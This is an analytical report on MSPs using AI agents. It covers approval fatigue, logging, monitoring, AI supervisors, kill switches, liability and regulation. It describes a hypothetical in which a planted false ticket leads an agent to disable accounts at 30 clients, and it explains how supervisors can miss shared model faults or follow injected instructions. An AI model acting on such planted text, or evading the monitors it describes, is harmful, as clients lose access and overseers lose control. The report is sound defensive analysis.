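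*Companies seeking an MSP doubt their ability to spot cyberattacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security vendor Barracuda, which found that companies looking for a provider doubt they could spot an attack and want someone to explain security to them in plain language. WatchGuard's *SMBs Hit a Cybersecurity Breaking Point as 91% Fear AI-Driven Attacks* reports that most businesses think they have enough staff, but WatchGuard concludes that threats have outpaced what those staff can manage. The press release mentions nearly 1,000 respondents, but WatchGuard's description of the method gives 842 IT and security professionals, at organisations with 2 to 2,499 employees in 20 countries. A survey of IT professionals will largely miss firms that have none, so it probably makes small businesses look better staffed than they are.

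The provider is more likely to notice, at least during the day, because a technician might see an odd entry in a ticket or take a call from a puzzled client. But an agent closes a ticket once it classifies the problem as solved, and technicians have little reason to reread closed tickets.

Small firms find it harder to watch agents at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before holidays and sickness. Most British providers have fewer than ten staff, and even a firm of nine would need almost half its workforce to provide that cover.

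N-able's *State of the SOC Report* (2026) describes holiday attacks that criminals deliberately launched in the early morning, when companies' own teams were unavailable. One began at 5 a.m. on 25 December. N-able says it contained the attack in under ten minutes because its security operations centre (SOC) watches many organisations' alerts around the clock. A provider without such a service might not have seen the alerts until after the holiday.

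### Alert load

In October 2026, N-able (2026) published research in which 75.5% of organisations did not fully trust AI to fix security problems without human review. ChannelBuzz.ca's *The Buzz* (2026) summarised the research as showing that managed service providers were struggling with alert noise as well as trust. N-able also found, probably in the same survey, that 86.1% of respondents had seen alert volumes rise and 54.8% thought noise regularly impaired their incident response. The respondents were 595 cybersecurity professionals in the UK and US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The AI Fog*, a webinar page that N-able sponsored. The alert figures are respondents' opinions of their own workload, and N-able sells products meant to reduce it.

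According to N-able's SOC report, the company's centre handled 909,155 alerts between March and December 2025, or just over two a minute. If each alert took an analyst five minutes, ten analysts would have to be on duty at all times, which would mean employing more than 40. N-able reports that AI automates up to 90% of its investigation work. If software could fully deal with 90% of the alerts, about 300 a day would remain, enough to require one analyst on duty at all times.

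Those alerts came from all of the centre's customers, so they don't show how many a single provider receives. The security vendor Heimdal and its partner FutureSafe surveyed 80 North American MSPs in the first half of 2025, and 56% reported alert fatigue daily or weekly, according to a paid press release on TechRound. With only 80 respondents, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. In the same release, 75% reported fatigue at least monthly, which must include the 56%. MSP Channel's *Tool sprawl* mistakenly calls this "another 75%", which would bring the total to 131%.

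Heimdal also found that providers with seven or more security tools had nearly twice as much fatigue, and that those with many false alarms were three times as likely to miss a real incident. This does not prove that the tools are the cause, because busy providers may have both more tools and more incidents. Kaseya's research points the same way, though. ChannelBuzz.ca's *Why simpler security could mean stronger security for MSPs* (2026) reports that managing the tools meant to prevent attacks has itself become a difficulty. An AI agent that asks for approvals adds to the messages the same few people must handle.

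### The load of approvals

Suppose a provider's agents propose 400 actions a day and a technician needs two minutes to check each one. Review then takes 13.3 hours a day, more than half of three technicians' combined working hours. The table shows how the review time changes with the number of actions and the time each check takes.

| Actions checked per day | Time for each | Total time | Share of three technicians' day |
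|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 minutes | 13.3 hours | 56% |
| 400 | 30 seconds | 3.3 hours | 14% |
| 400 | 5 minutes | 33.3 hours | 139% |
| 800 | 2 minutes | 26.7 hours | 111% |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | 14% |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 7% |

A provider can save the same ten hours by cutting the number of checks to 100 or by cutting each check to 30 seconds. Doing fewer checks requires someone to decide which actions matter, but busy technicians shorten checks without anyone having to decide on the change or acknowledge it.

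A provider with 1,000 tickets a month receives about 48 per working day, so 400 actions a day would be about eight per ticket. That is plausible if the agent needs approval for every lookup, but too high if it needs approval only for changes. Checking eight actions would take more than 15 minutes. ConnectWise claims its zofiQ agents save five to ten minutes per ticket, so a provider that checked every action could end up working longer than before.

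Requests for approval also pile up overnight. If the agents propose actions evenly around the clock and technicians work from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., 250 requests will be waiting in the morning. Clearing them would take one technician the whole day, and a client locked out at 9 p.m. would wait all night.

Vendors want providers to take on more work with the same staff. ConnectWise advertised greater service capacity "without added headcount" when it expanded zofiQ, and a customer said it felt like gaining two analysts without hiring. N-able aims to help providers support more customers without adding complexity, according to MSSP Alert's *N-able Is Using AI to Make Cyber Resilience for SMBs and MSPs*. A provider near the middle of the trade surveys, with about 25 employees and 500 to 1,000 endpoints, has 20 to 40 endpoints per employee and somewhat more per technician. If it doubled its endpoints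 without hiring, and the agents' requests also doubled, reviewing them would take more time than three technicians work in a day.

The evidence that people want humans to approve AI actions is stronger than the evidence that humans do this well. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which 77% of respondents hesitated to let AI act without human approval. But users of one coding agent accepted nearly all of its permission prompts, and Heimdal's survey links frequent false alarms to missed incidents. Neither result comes from technicians approving commands on clients' computers, but both suggest that someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a day is poorly prepared to catch a harmful one.

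A provider can measure how often its technicians catch bad requests by adding a few wrong but harmless ones to the approval queue, such as a request to restart a test computer belonging to a different client from the one in the ticket. If technicians approve half of them, the approval step offers much less protection than it appears to.

### What a log has to record

Someone who investigates an agent's action needs to know what the agent was asked to do, what it read, what it did, whose access rights it used and what happened as a result.

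| Record | What it would hold for the printer ticket | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Her email, with its sender and time | Nobody can tell whether she or an outsider asked |
| The text the model read | The email, the device record and any documentation, as they were at that moment | A hostile or outdated sentence goes unfound |
| The tool call | "Restart the print spooler", with the exact computer name | The ticket shows a fix, but not which computer the agent touched |
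| The identity used | The agent's own account and token | The log points to a technician |
| The result | The console's reply that the service is running | A failed action can pass for a successful one |

These records are usually spread over several systems. The ticketing system has the email, the AI application has the text and the tool call, and the console has the account. Unless every system stores the same ticket number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is slow if the agent handled six printer problems in the same afternoon.

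The log should keep a copy of the text the agent used from the ticket or documentation page, because a linked page can change. If a technician corrects a wrong router address on Tuesday, the page will no longer show why the agent acted as it did on Monday. The log should also record what the agent reads, since an agent can leak a client's data without changing anything in the console. It should include the model version and the name of anyone who approved the action, so that the provider can find other tickets with the same fault.

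An agent's own explanation is useful but is weaker evidence than the text and the tool call, because a model can write a plausible reason for a mistake. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or a confused or hijacked agent could remove the evidence.

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. A full copy of what an agent read at a dental practice will contain patients' names and perhaps a password that someone pasted into an email. The provider has to restrict who can open the logs and delete old ones, but an agent's mistake may take months to surface, and the old logs may be needed to investigate it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for a short time and the record of tool calls for longer.

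Logs become misleading when the agent uses a technician's login. Suppose the console lists 60 actions under a senior technician's name on one afternoon, 50 of them the agent's, and one of the 60 switched off a client's firewall. The technician denies doing it. His colleagues may change his password, thinking a criminal stole it, when they should be reading the ticket the agent was working on. Meanwhile, the agent carries on with an API token that the new password doesn't affect.

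N-able's SOC report lists audit logs of AI decisions and analysis of AI behaviour among the defences a company needs, but says most organisations do not yet monitor AI as a possible target for attackers.

### Why a bad action looks like ordinary work

Remote administration involves the same actions as an intrusion, such as running scripts, creating accounts and changing security settings, so the two are hard to tell apart. The N-able report gives the example of an attack that produces three alerts. An analyst might attribute a login from an unusual place to travel, and a network scan to legitimate IT activity. A suspicious script on an endpoint looks worse, but its context is unclear. The attack becomes obvious only when someone connects the three alerts.

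A hostile or mistaken AI agent would give even fewer clues. Its commands come from the provider's usual console, under an authorized account, and run as Local System, just as routine commands do. There may be no unusual login. Zorz (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, reported that the intruders in the ConnectWise backup attack signed in as the vendor's own application. The title of ChannelBuzz.ca's *Logging in, not breaking in* (2026), an interview about thousands of incidents that Blackpoint Cyber handled, describes the same practice among attackers generally.

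Agents also make some of the old warning signs less useful. If a technician's account ran 40 scripts at 3 a.m., that used to justify a phone call. Once an agent uses that account every night, the same activity looks normal, and an attacker who steals the login can go unnoticed. Giving agents separate accounts would restore much of the warning signs' usefulness, because a technician's login at 3 a.m. would be unusual again and an agent's account should do only a narrow range of things.

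### Checking only the actions that matter most

A provider that cannot properly review 400 actions may still be able to review 20 high-impact ones. At five minutes each, as in the table, those reviews take less than two hours, and the technician has time to read the original ticket. High-impact actions would include anything that reaches many endpoints, deletes data, changes who has access or weakens a security setting. The console has to identify them by fixed rules, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge its risk. The rules should also catch a small action that the agent repeats at many clients.

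The other 380 actions then go ahead unseen, and some will be wrong. Random checks are a decent way to find a recurring fault, such as an agent switching off a security setting, though by then it may have done so at several clients. If four of the 380 are bad each day and a technician looks at 20, the chance of finding at least one is about 20% on any day and about two-thirds over a five-day week, assuming he recognises a bad action when he sees it. The checks add 40 minutes of work a day.

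### Paying someone else to watch

Many small providers cover nights by paying a company that runs a security operations center (SOC). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 85% of security professionals prefer to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. A small firm would need four or five people to staff one seat around the clock, so it can only afford to share a team with hundreds of other firms.

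The published evidence that outside help reduces harm is encouraging but weak. Cynet, a security vendor, surveyed 1,600 people in nine countries and found that 60% of in-house teams had a security incident in the past two years, compared with 22% of MSP clients (SC Media, *MSPs lead in AI security adoption over in-house teams, report finds*, 2026). The two groups probably differ in size and in how attractive they are to attackers. An in-house security team may also record incidents that an MSP client such as a dental practice would never hear about, so the lower figure may partly reflect worse detection.

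Monitoring helps most when it covers the systems where the damage happens. In October, Huntress, an outside monitor, helped one New York provider check its clients. ConnectWise could see less. *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026) reported that the company had observed "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, while its partners might still be at risk.

Monitoring an AI agent requires data from the provider's console and the text the agent read. A monitoring service that watches only endpoints and cloud logins receives neither. It might see a script run as Local System, recognise the provider's remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool, and treat the script as maintenance. A provider should ask whether the service collects console logs, whether it can tell agents from technicians, and whether it may block the provider's own accounts at 3 a.m. if nobody answers the phone.

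The monitor will make mistakes as well. Automated responses at N-able's SOC disabled accounts 73,401 times in the ten months, or about 240 a day, and reset 47,656 passwords. N-able presents the totals as a sign of how many attacks get past login checks. Some of those accounts will have belonged to employees who had done nothing wrong, but N-able does not say how many.

### Stopping everything

An emergency stop limits harm after someone has noticed it. ConnectWise used one in October 2026, when it shut down its Cloud Backup service during the break-in. Published accounts disagree about how long the shutdown came after detection. McCallion dates the detection to 16 October, one day before the shutdown. Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO Sees ‘Light At End Of Tunnel’*, reported on 19 October that the investigation had begun five days earlier, on about the 14th. According to Microsoft, the attackers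 turned to ConnectWise only on the 15th, so detection on the 16th is more likely. The same group sometimes gained privileged access within hours, so even a one-day delay is long.

The stop also cut thousands of providers off from two other products, SaaS Security and Cloud Management, according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). To reconnect, each provider had to grant access again, which took 5 to 10 minutes per client's tenant. A provider with 200 clients on the service would have spent 17 to 33 hours on it. According to Kovar, ConnectWise restored the service in stages, starting with access to backup data and letting some partners in early to test it.

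Providers hesitate to use a switch that disrupts this much work, so they need one that stops only the agent. They can turn off NinjaOne's built-in agent and keep using the rest of the console. For an outside agent, they can revoke its token, provided no technician uses the same one. Revoking the token blocks new requests but may not cancel scripts already waiting in the console or tasks the agent scheduled earlier. Someone has to find and stop those separately, and listing them is much easier before an incident than during one.

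Any technician should be allowed to stop the agent without asking the owner. A mistaken stop slows service for a few hours, which is minor compared with a bad change at dozens of clients. Clients also need a way to stop the agent. For most of them, that means a phone number somebody answers at night, because a dentist who sees files disappearing can otherwise do little except unplug the computers.

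### AI that watches AI

Only software can keep up with hundreds of agent actions at all hours, so vendors have begun to sell AI supervisors. ConnectWise's Oversight Agent continuously monitors tickets, service levels (the response times a provider has promised) and the activity of other agents, and flags risks and inconsistencies. Much of this is quality control, such as flagging a ticket that is about to miss its deadline. ConnectWise's announcement doesn't describe the agent blocking a command before it runs, and a person still has to read the flags, including those raised overnight.

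Blackpoint's agent acts by itself. It looks for criminals who have taken over Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace accounts, and *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that it contains them "in as little as 21 seconds". The company trained it on years of analysts' decisions and on data from more than a million endpoints. For months it could only make recommendations, which analysts compared with what they would have done. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, and other vendors could copy it.

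The 21-second figure is a best case from the company that sells the product. Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, did not give an average, the share of attacks missed or the number of innocent users locked out. Blackpoint's agent monitors for stolen logins, not for bad commands in an RMM console. If a provider's own agent ran the wrong script at 40 clients, Blackpoint's product, as described, would not detect the mistake because no stolen login would be involved.

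ConnectWise, Blackpoint and N-able rely on their own data or customers' praise, and none cites an outside test of how often its AI misses something. Customers' confidence in AI is a poor substitute for such a test. In a survey by the security company Arctic Wolf, 72% of respondents believed AI was better than people at identifying threats, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*.

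A supervisor catches fewer mistakes if it fails in the same situations as the agent it supervises. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 20 mistakes in a five-day week. A supervisor that catches 90% of them lets about two through. Now suppose both run on the same model, and half of the mistakes come from something that model consistently gets wrong. The supervisor misses all 10 of those and about one of the others, so about 11 get through. ConnectWise's announcement doesn't identify the models behind its working agents or the Oversight Agent. Hostile text causes a similar problem, because a supervisor that reads the same ticket may follow the same planted instruction.

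A more basic weakness is that the Oversight Agent is part of the platform it monitors, so an attacker who controlled the platform might be able to switch it off or feed it false records. An ordinary shutdown can also interrupt monitoring. When ConnectWise closed its backup service, its SaaS Security product went offline too, and when N-able took its hosted N-central servers down in November, providers lost their usual view of clients' computers. A provider that buys both N-able's RMM tool and its monitoring service should find out whether the monitoring would still work with N-central switched off.

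A provider could use one company's agent to do the work and another company's service to watch it. The service would run on a different model, use a separate login and take its data directly from the endpoints. This separation costs more and is less convenient. The service would need permission to read everything and to stop the agent, but not to run commands of its own, or somebody would have to watch it too. The provider can then test the arrangement by having the agent's account create a harmless test user on one of the provider's own computers late on a Saturday, and recording how long it takes before anyone calls.

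## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

A client harmed by its provider's AI agent will usually have to claim against the provider, because it rarely has a contract with anyone else involved. The provider may then try to recover money from the software vendor or the AI developer, but their contract terms may let it recover little. No well-known court ruling covers how to divide such a loss. The main British and European cyber security rules for providers mostly leave out firms with fewer than 50 staff, and about nine in ten British providers are that small.

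### A false ticket and 30 clients

Suppose the invented provider with 200 clients lets its agent disable any client employee's Microsoft 365 account, so it can lock out criminals at night. At 7 p.m. on a Sunday, a false ticket that looks like a warning from the provider's monitoring service reports stolen logins at 30 clients. The agent disables every account at all 30. The technicians find out at 8 a.m. on Monday, when clients start calling, and need the whole day to restore the accounts.

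Thirty client firms lost a day's work, though nobody stole or deleted anything. If each has 25 staff and a lost day costs $300 per person, the loss is $7,500 per firm and $225,000 in total. One accounting firm also missed a filing deadline, which cost it another $40,000.

The person who sent the ticket is most to blame, but the clients will probably never find out who it was. The provider gave the agent rights at every client and required no approval. The RMM vendor's software let one token disable 750 accounts in a night, and the AI developer's model treated the ticket as genuine. The clients controlled almost nothing, although the provider might argue that each had approved the administrator role the agent used.

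### What the contracts would probably cover

A provider's contract typically promises reasonable care and limits what the provider must pay if it falls short. Suppose the limit is three months' fees. A client that pays $24,000 a year could recover up to $6,000 of its $7,500 loss, but the accounting firm could recover only $6,000 of its $47,500 loss. A court might reject an unreasonable limit, but suing could easily cost more than the sum in dispute.

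The client would normally have to show that the provider was careless. The trade publication Business of Tech argues that when an agent acts under an identity the provider set up or manages, people will treat the provider as the "operator of record". This is an opinion, not a legal rule, but it is a reasonable guess because the provider chose the agent's permissions and could have limited them.

The provider would have a harder time recovering its losses from the vendor. The vendor can reply that its console received valid commands with a valid token, much as ServiceNow told a researcher in 2025 that its agents were behaving as intended. The provider's claim would be stronger if the vendor had built the agent itself or advertised an approval step that failed. If the provider had connected an outside model, the vendor could blame that model, while the model's developer could point to the permissions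 the agent was given.

AI developers publish figures on how often their models follow planted instructions, so a provider would struggle to argue that it had no warning. The same figures also show that the developer knew of the weakness.

| Party | What it controlled | What its contract probably covers | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Approval of the provider's cloud roles | A claim against the provider, up to a limit | Whether approving a role for technicians also means accepting an agent's use of it |
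| Provider | The agent's rights, limits and approval steps | Reasonable care towards clients | Whether letting an agent act without approval counts as reasonable care |
| RMM vendor | The console, its tokens and any rate limits | Working software for the provider, often with damages limited to fees | Whether a console without one-client tokens is defective |
| AI developer | The model and its safeguards | Access to the model, usually without a promise that its output is right | Whether the developer must pay when a model believes a false ticket |

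The client is the party least able to check beforehand how the provider manages its agent. A dentist who is one of a provider's 200 customers has little power to change the standard contract she signs. She probably can't judge whether an access token gives the agent too much access, or see the provider's logs.

### Who the insurers would pay

The provider's professional liability policy, which covers claims about poor work, seems the most likely to pay. Its cyber policy might also pay, but insurers could disagree about whether an agent acting on a fraudulent email counts as a security breach or an ordinary mistake. Coverage depends largely on each policy's wording.

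The payout also depends on whether the insurer counts the night as one event or 30. At $6,000 for each of the 30 clients, the claims total $180,000. If the provider must pay the first $10,000 of each event, the insurer pays $170,000 for one event but nothing for 30, because each client's claim is below $10,000.

For larger losses, the provider would be better off if the insurer treated the claims as 30 events instead of one. Suppose the contracts did not limit liability and each client lost $100,000. A policy that paid at most $1 million per event would cover only a third of the $3 million if the claims counted as a single event. It would pay $2.7 million if they were counted separately, unless it also had an annual limit. A provider should ask its insurer to confirm in writing how it would count such claims before connecting an agent.

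Clients may have their own insurance policies that cover income lost when an IT supplier fails. These policies often start to pay only after a waiting period of several hours, which could be much of a one-day outage.

Insurers may also set conditions. Business of Tech cites a backup company's claim that cyber insurers increasingly expect backups that nobody can delete. If a provider told its insurer that a technician approved every change, then later switched off the approval step to save time, the insurer might refuse to pay.

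### What governments advise

The most relevant official advice for clients predates providers' use of AI agents. In May 2022, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US jointly issued *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*. They recommend that each contract state whether the provider or the customer is responsible for tasks such as detecting and responding to attacks. Customers should be able to see the provider's activity on their networks and be told about suspected as well as confirmed incidents. Providers should keep important logs for at least six months and never reuse administrator credentials across customers.

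Most of this guidance applies to agents unchanged. A single token that can disable accounts at 30 clients has much the same weakness as an administrator password reused across them. But the NCSC and its partners also expect customers to check the connections between their own systems and the provider's, and to make sure someone audits the provider's accounts. A small customer, such as a dental practice, may have hired a provider because it can't do this kind of work itself.

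CISA's 2023 plan for RMM software calls for vendors, providers and government to cooperate by sharing information about threats, maintaining that community, educating users and spreading CISA's warnings more widely. It places no binding duties on anyone and does not cover AI agents. CISA also cites a 2021 survey in which only 13% of small and medium-sized critical infrastructure firms knew of or followed its guidance. The share among dentists and accountants may well be lower.

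In May 2026, six agencies from the same five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to a summary by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the guidance also calls for gradual deployment, explicit accountability and human oversight.

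Two of the agencies' examples resemble a provider's work. In one, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information, and an attacker gets into it through an outside component that nobody had reviewed properly. In the other, an agent that installs patches also deletes firewall logs because someone outside the IT group asked it to. Both agents work inside a single organisation, so the examples do not address how a provider and its clients should divide responsibility.

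Taken literally, the advice rules out several products on sale, since resetting an employee's password is a sensitive task. Providers will probably treat it as a warning instead of a ban. A client could still use it in court as evidence that a careful provider would not have let an agent disable accounts everywhere.

The NCSC also published its own guidance in May, advising organisations to start small and plan for an agent's failure, misuse or loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August it urged tight access controls, human oversight and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Sandboxing a provider's agent is difficult because its job is to change other companies' systems.

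### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, sets security duties for important industries and covers managed service providers directly. It generally applies to medium and large firms, those with at least 50 staff or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. They must manage security risks, including risks from their own suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Each member state applies the directive through its own law.

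#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make similar changes, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as largely in line with NIS2. The Bill was still not law in early December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords are due to return to the Bill on 7 December.

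The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that medium and large providers would need proportionate security measures and would answer to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator. The existing rules that the Bill extends already cover human error and equipment failure as well as attacks, so an agent's mistake could probably count if it was serious enough. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the Bill would also cover providers based abroad. The duties on providers will start only when ministers pass further regulations, after a consultation.

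Most providers would be exempt from the Bill. The trade association ADS expects it to cover around 1,000 service providers (*Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*), about 8% of the 12,867 that Frontier Economics counted. It would not cover the provider in the example if that provider had 25 staff. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill in committee, called size "one proxy for risk" and pointed out that regulators could still bring in smaller providers as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). That power is meant for firms that essential services depend on, so a provider that mostly serves dentists and accountants seems unlikely to qualify.

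If the provider had 60 staff and the incident was serious enough to report, it would have to send the regulator a first notice by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and a full report by 8 a.m. on Thursday. According to Business Quarter, the duty to tell customers starts after the full report. Notice that late would be of little use to the 30 clients, who had known since Monday morning, and it could come too late for clients whose antivirus program an agent had quietly switched off. A contract can require a same-day phone call, which would also reach people whose email accounts the agent had disabled.

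The government has changed its position on AI. In February, a minister rejected amendments on reporting AI-related incidents and called the Bill "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations will again set out the details.

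The government's summary describes penalties for providers that break the rules, but no compensation for their clients. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in the October budget to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The government has not decided whether software vendors would face new legal duties, claims from customers or both.

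Data protection law already covers small providers. Under the EU's GDPR and the UK's version of it, a provider that handles personal data for a client must protect that data and tell the client about a breach without undue delay. Losing access to records can count as a breach, so the 30-client case might qualify even though nobody stole anything. The client remains responsible to its own patients or customers.

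#### The United States

American federal rules apply to providers mostly through their clients' industries. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a provider that handles patient records for a dental practice generally has to sign a contract agreeing to protect them and to report breaches to the practice. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires many financial businesses, including tax preparers, to choose service providers that can protect customers' information and to reassess them periodically. A small accounting firm therefore has a legal duty to check its provider, but may not have the skills to do so. Both rules are mainly about protecting records, so they do little to settle who pays when a client loses a day of work.

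| Rules | Size threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Generally medium and large providers | In force through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium and large providers; smaller ones if designated as critical suppliers | Before Parliament |
| EU and UK data protection law | None for the basic duties | In force |
| HIPAA | None; depends on handling patient records | In force |
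| FTC Safeguards Rule | None for the duty to oversee providers, though the smallest client firms escape some other duties | In force |

### Rules and fixed costs

The case for regulation is that clients cannot get much protection on their own. A regulator could require providers to separate clients' credentials and disclose what their agents are allowed to do, and could check that they comply. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that a House of Lords committee urged ministers in November to widen the scope of cyber regulation.

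Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small provider as for a large one. Suppose that documentation, audits and legal advice cost $50,000 a year. A provider with 200 clients would pay $250 per client, about 1% of a $24,000 annual fee. A provider with 20 clients would pay $2,500 per client, more than 10% of the fee. Some small providers might close or merge, so each remaining management console would control more clients' computers. Some clients might also give up professional support, which would probably make their computers less safe.

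One amendment to the UK Bill, described in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), proposed capping the number of customers a provider could serve within a sector. A cap would limit the damage if a whole provider failed, but it would also force successful providers to turn customers away. Limiting how many clients one credential can reach would deal with the 30-client case and burden providers much less.

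Contracts are easier to change than laws. Business of Tech predicts that, after a widely publicised incident, provider contracts will require a list of agents' identities, written limits on their permissions and measured recovery targets. A client could ask now for a short written statement of what the agent may do without approval, how many clients' systems it can change in an hour and whether the provider's insurance covers its mistakes. A client such as a dentist could not verify the answers, but a false answer in writing would make a later claim against the provider easier.

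Rules for RMM vendors would spare small providers much of the cost. If a vendor made rate limits and tokens that work for only one client the default, thousands of providers would get these controls without building their own, which a provider with nine staff may not be able to do at all. Vendors would pass on some of the expense, and might withhold useful functions if they feared liability for every provider's mistakes. They also cannot stop a provider from giving an agent the broadest token available.
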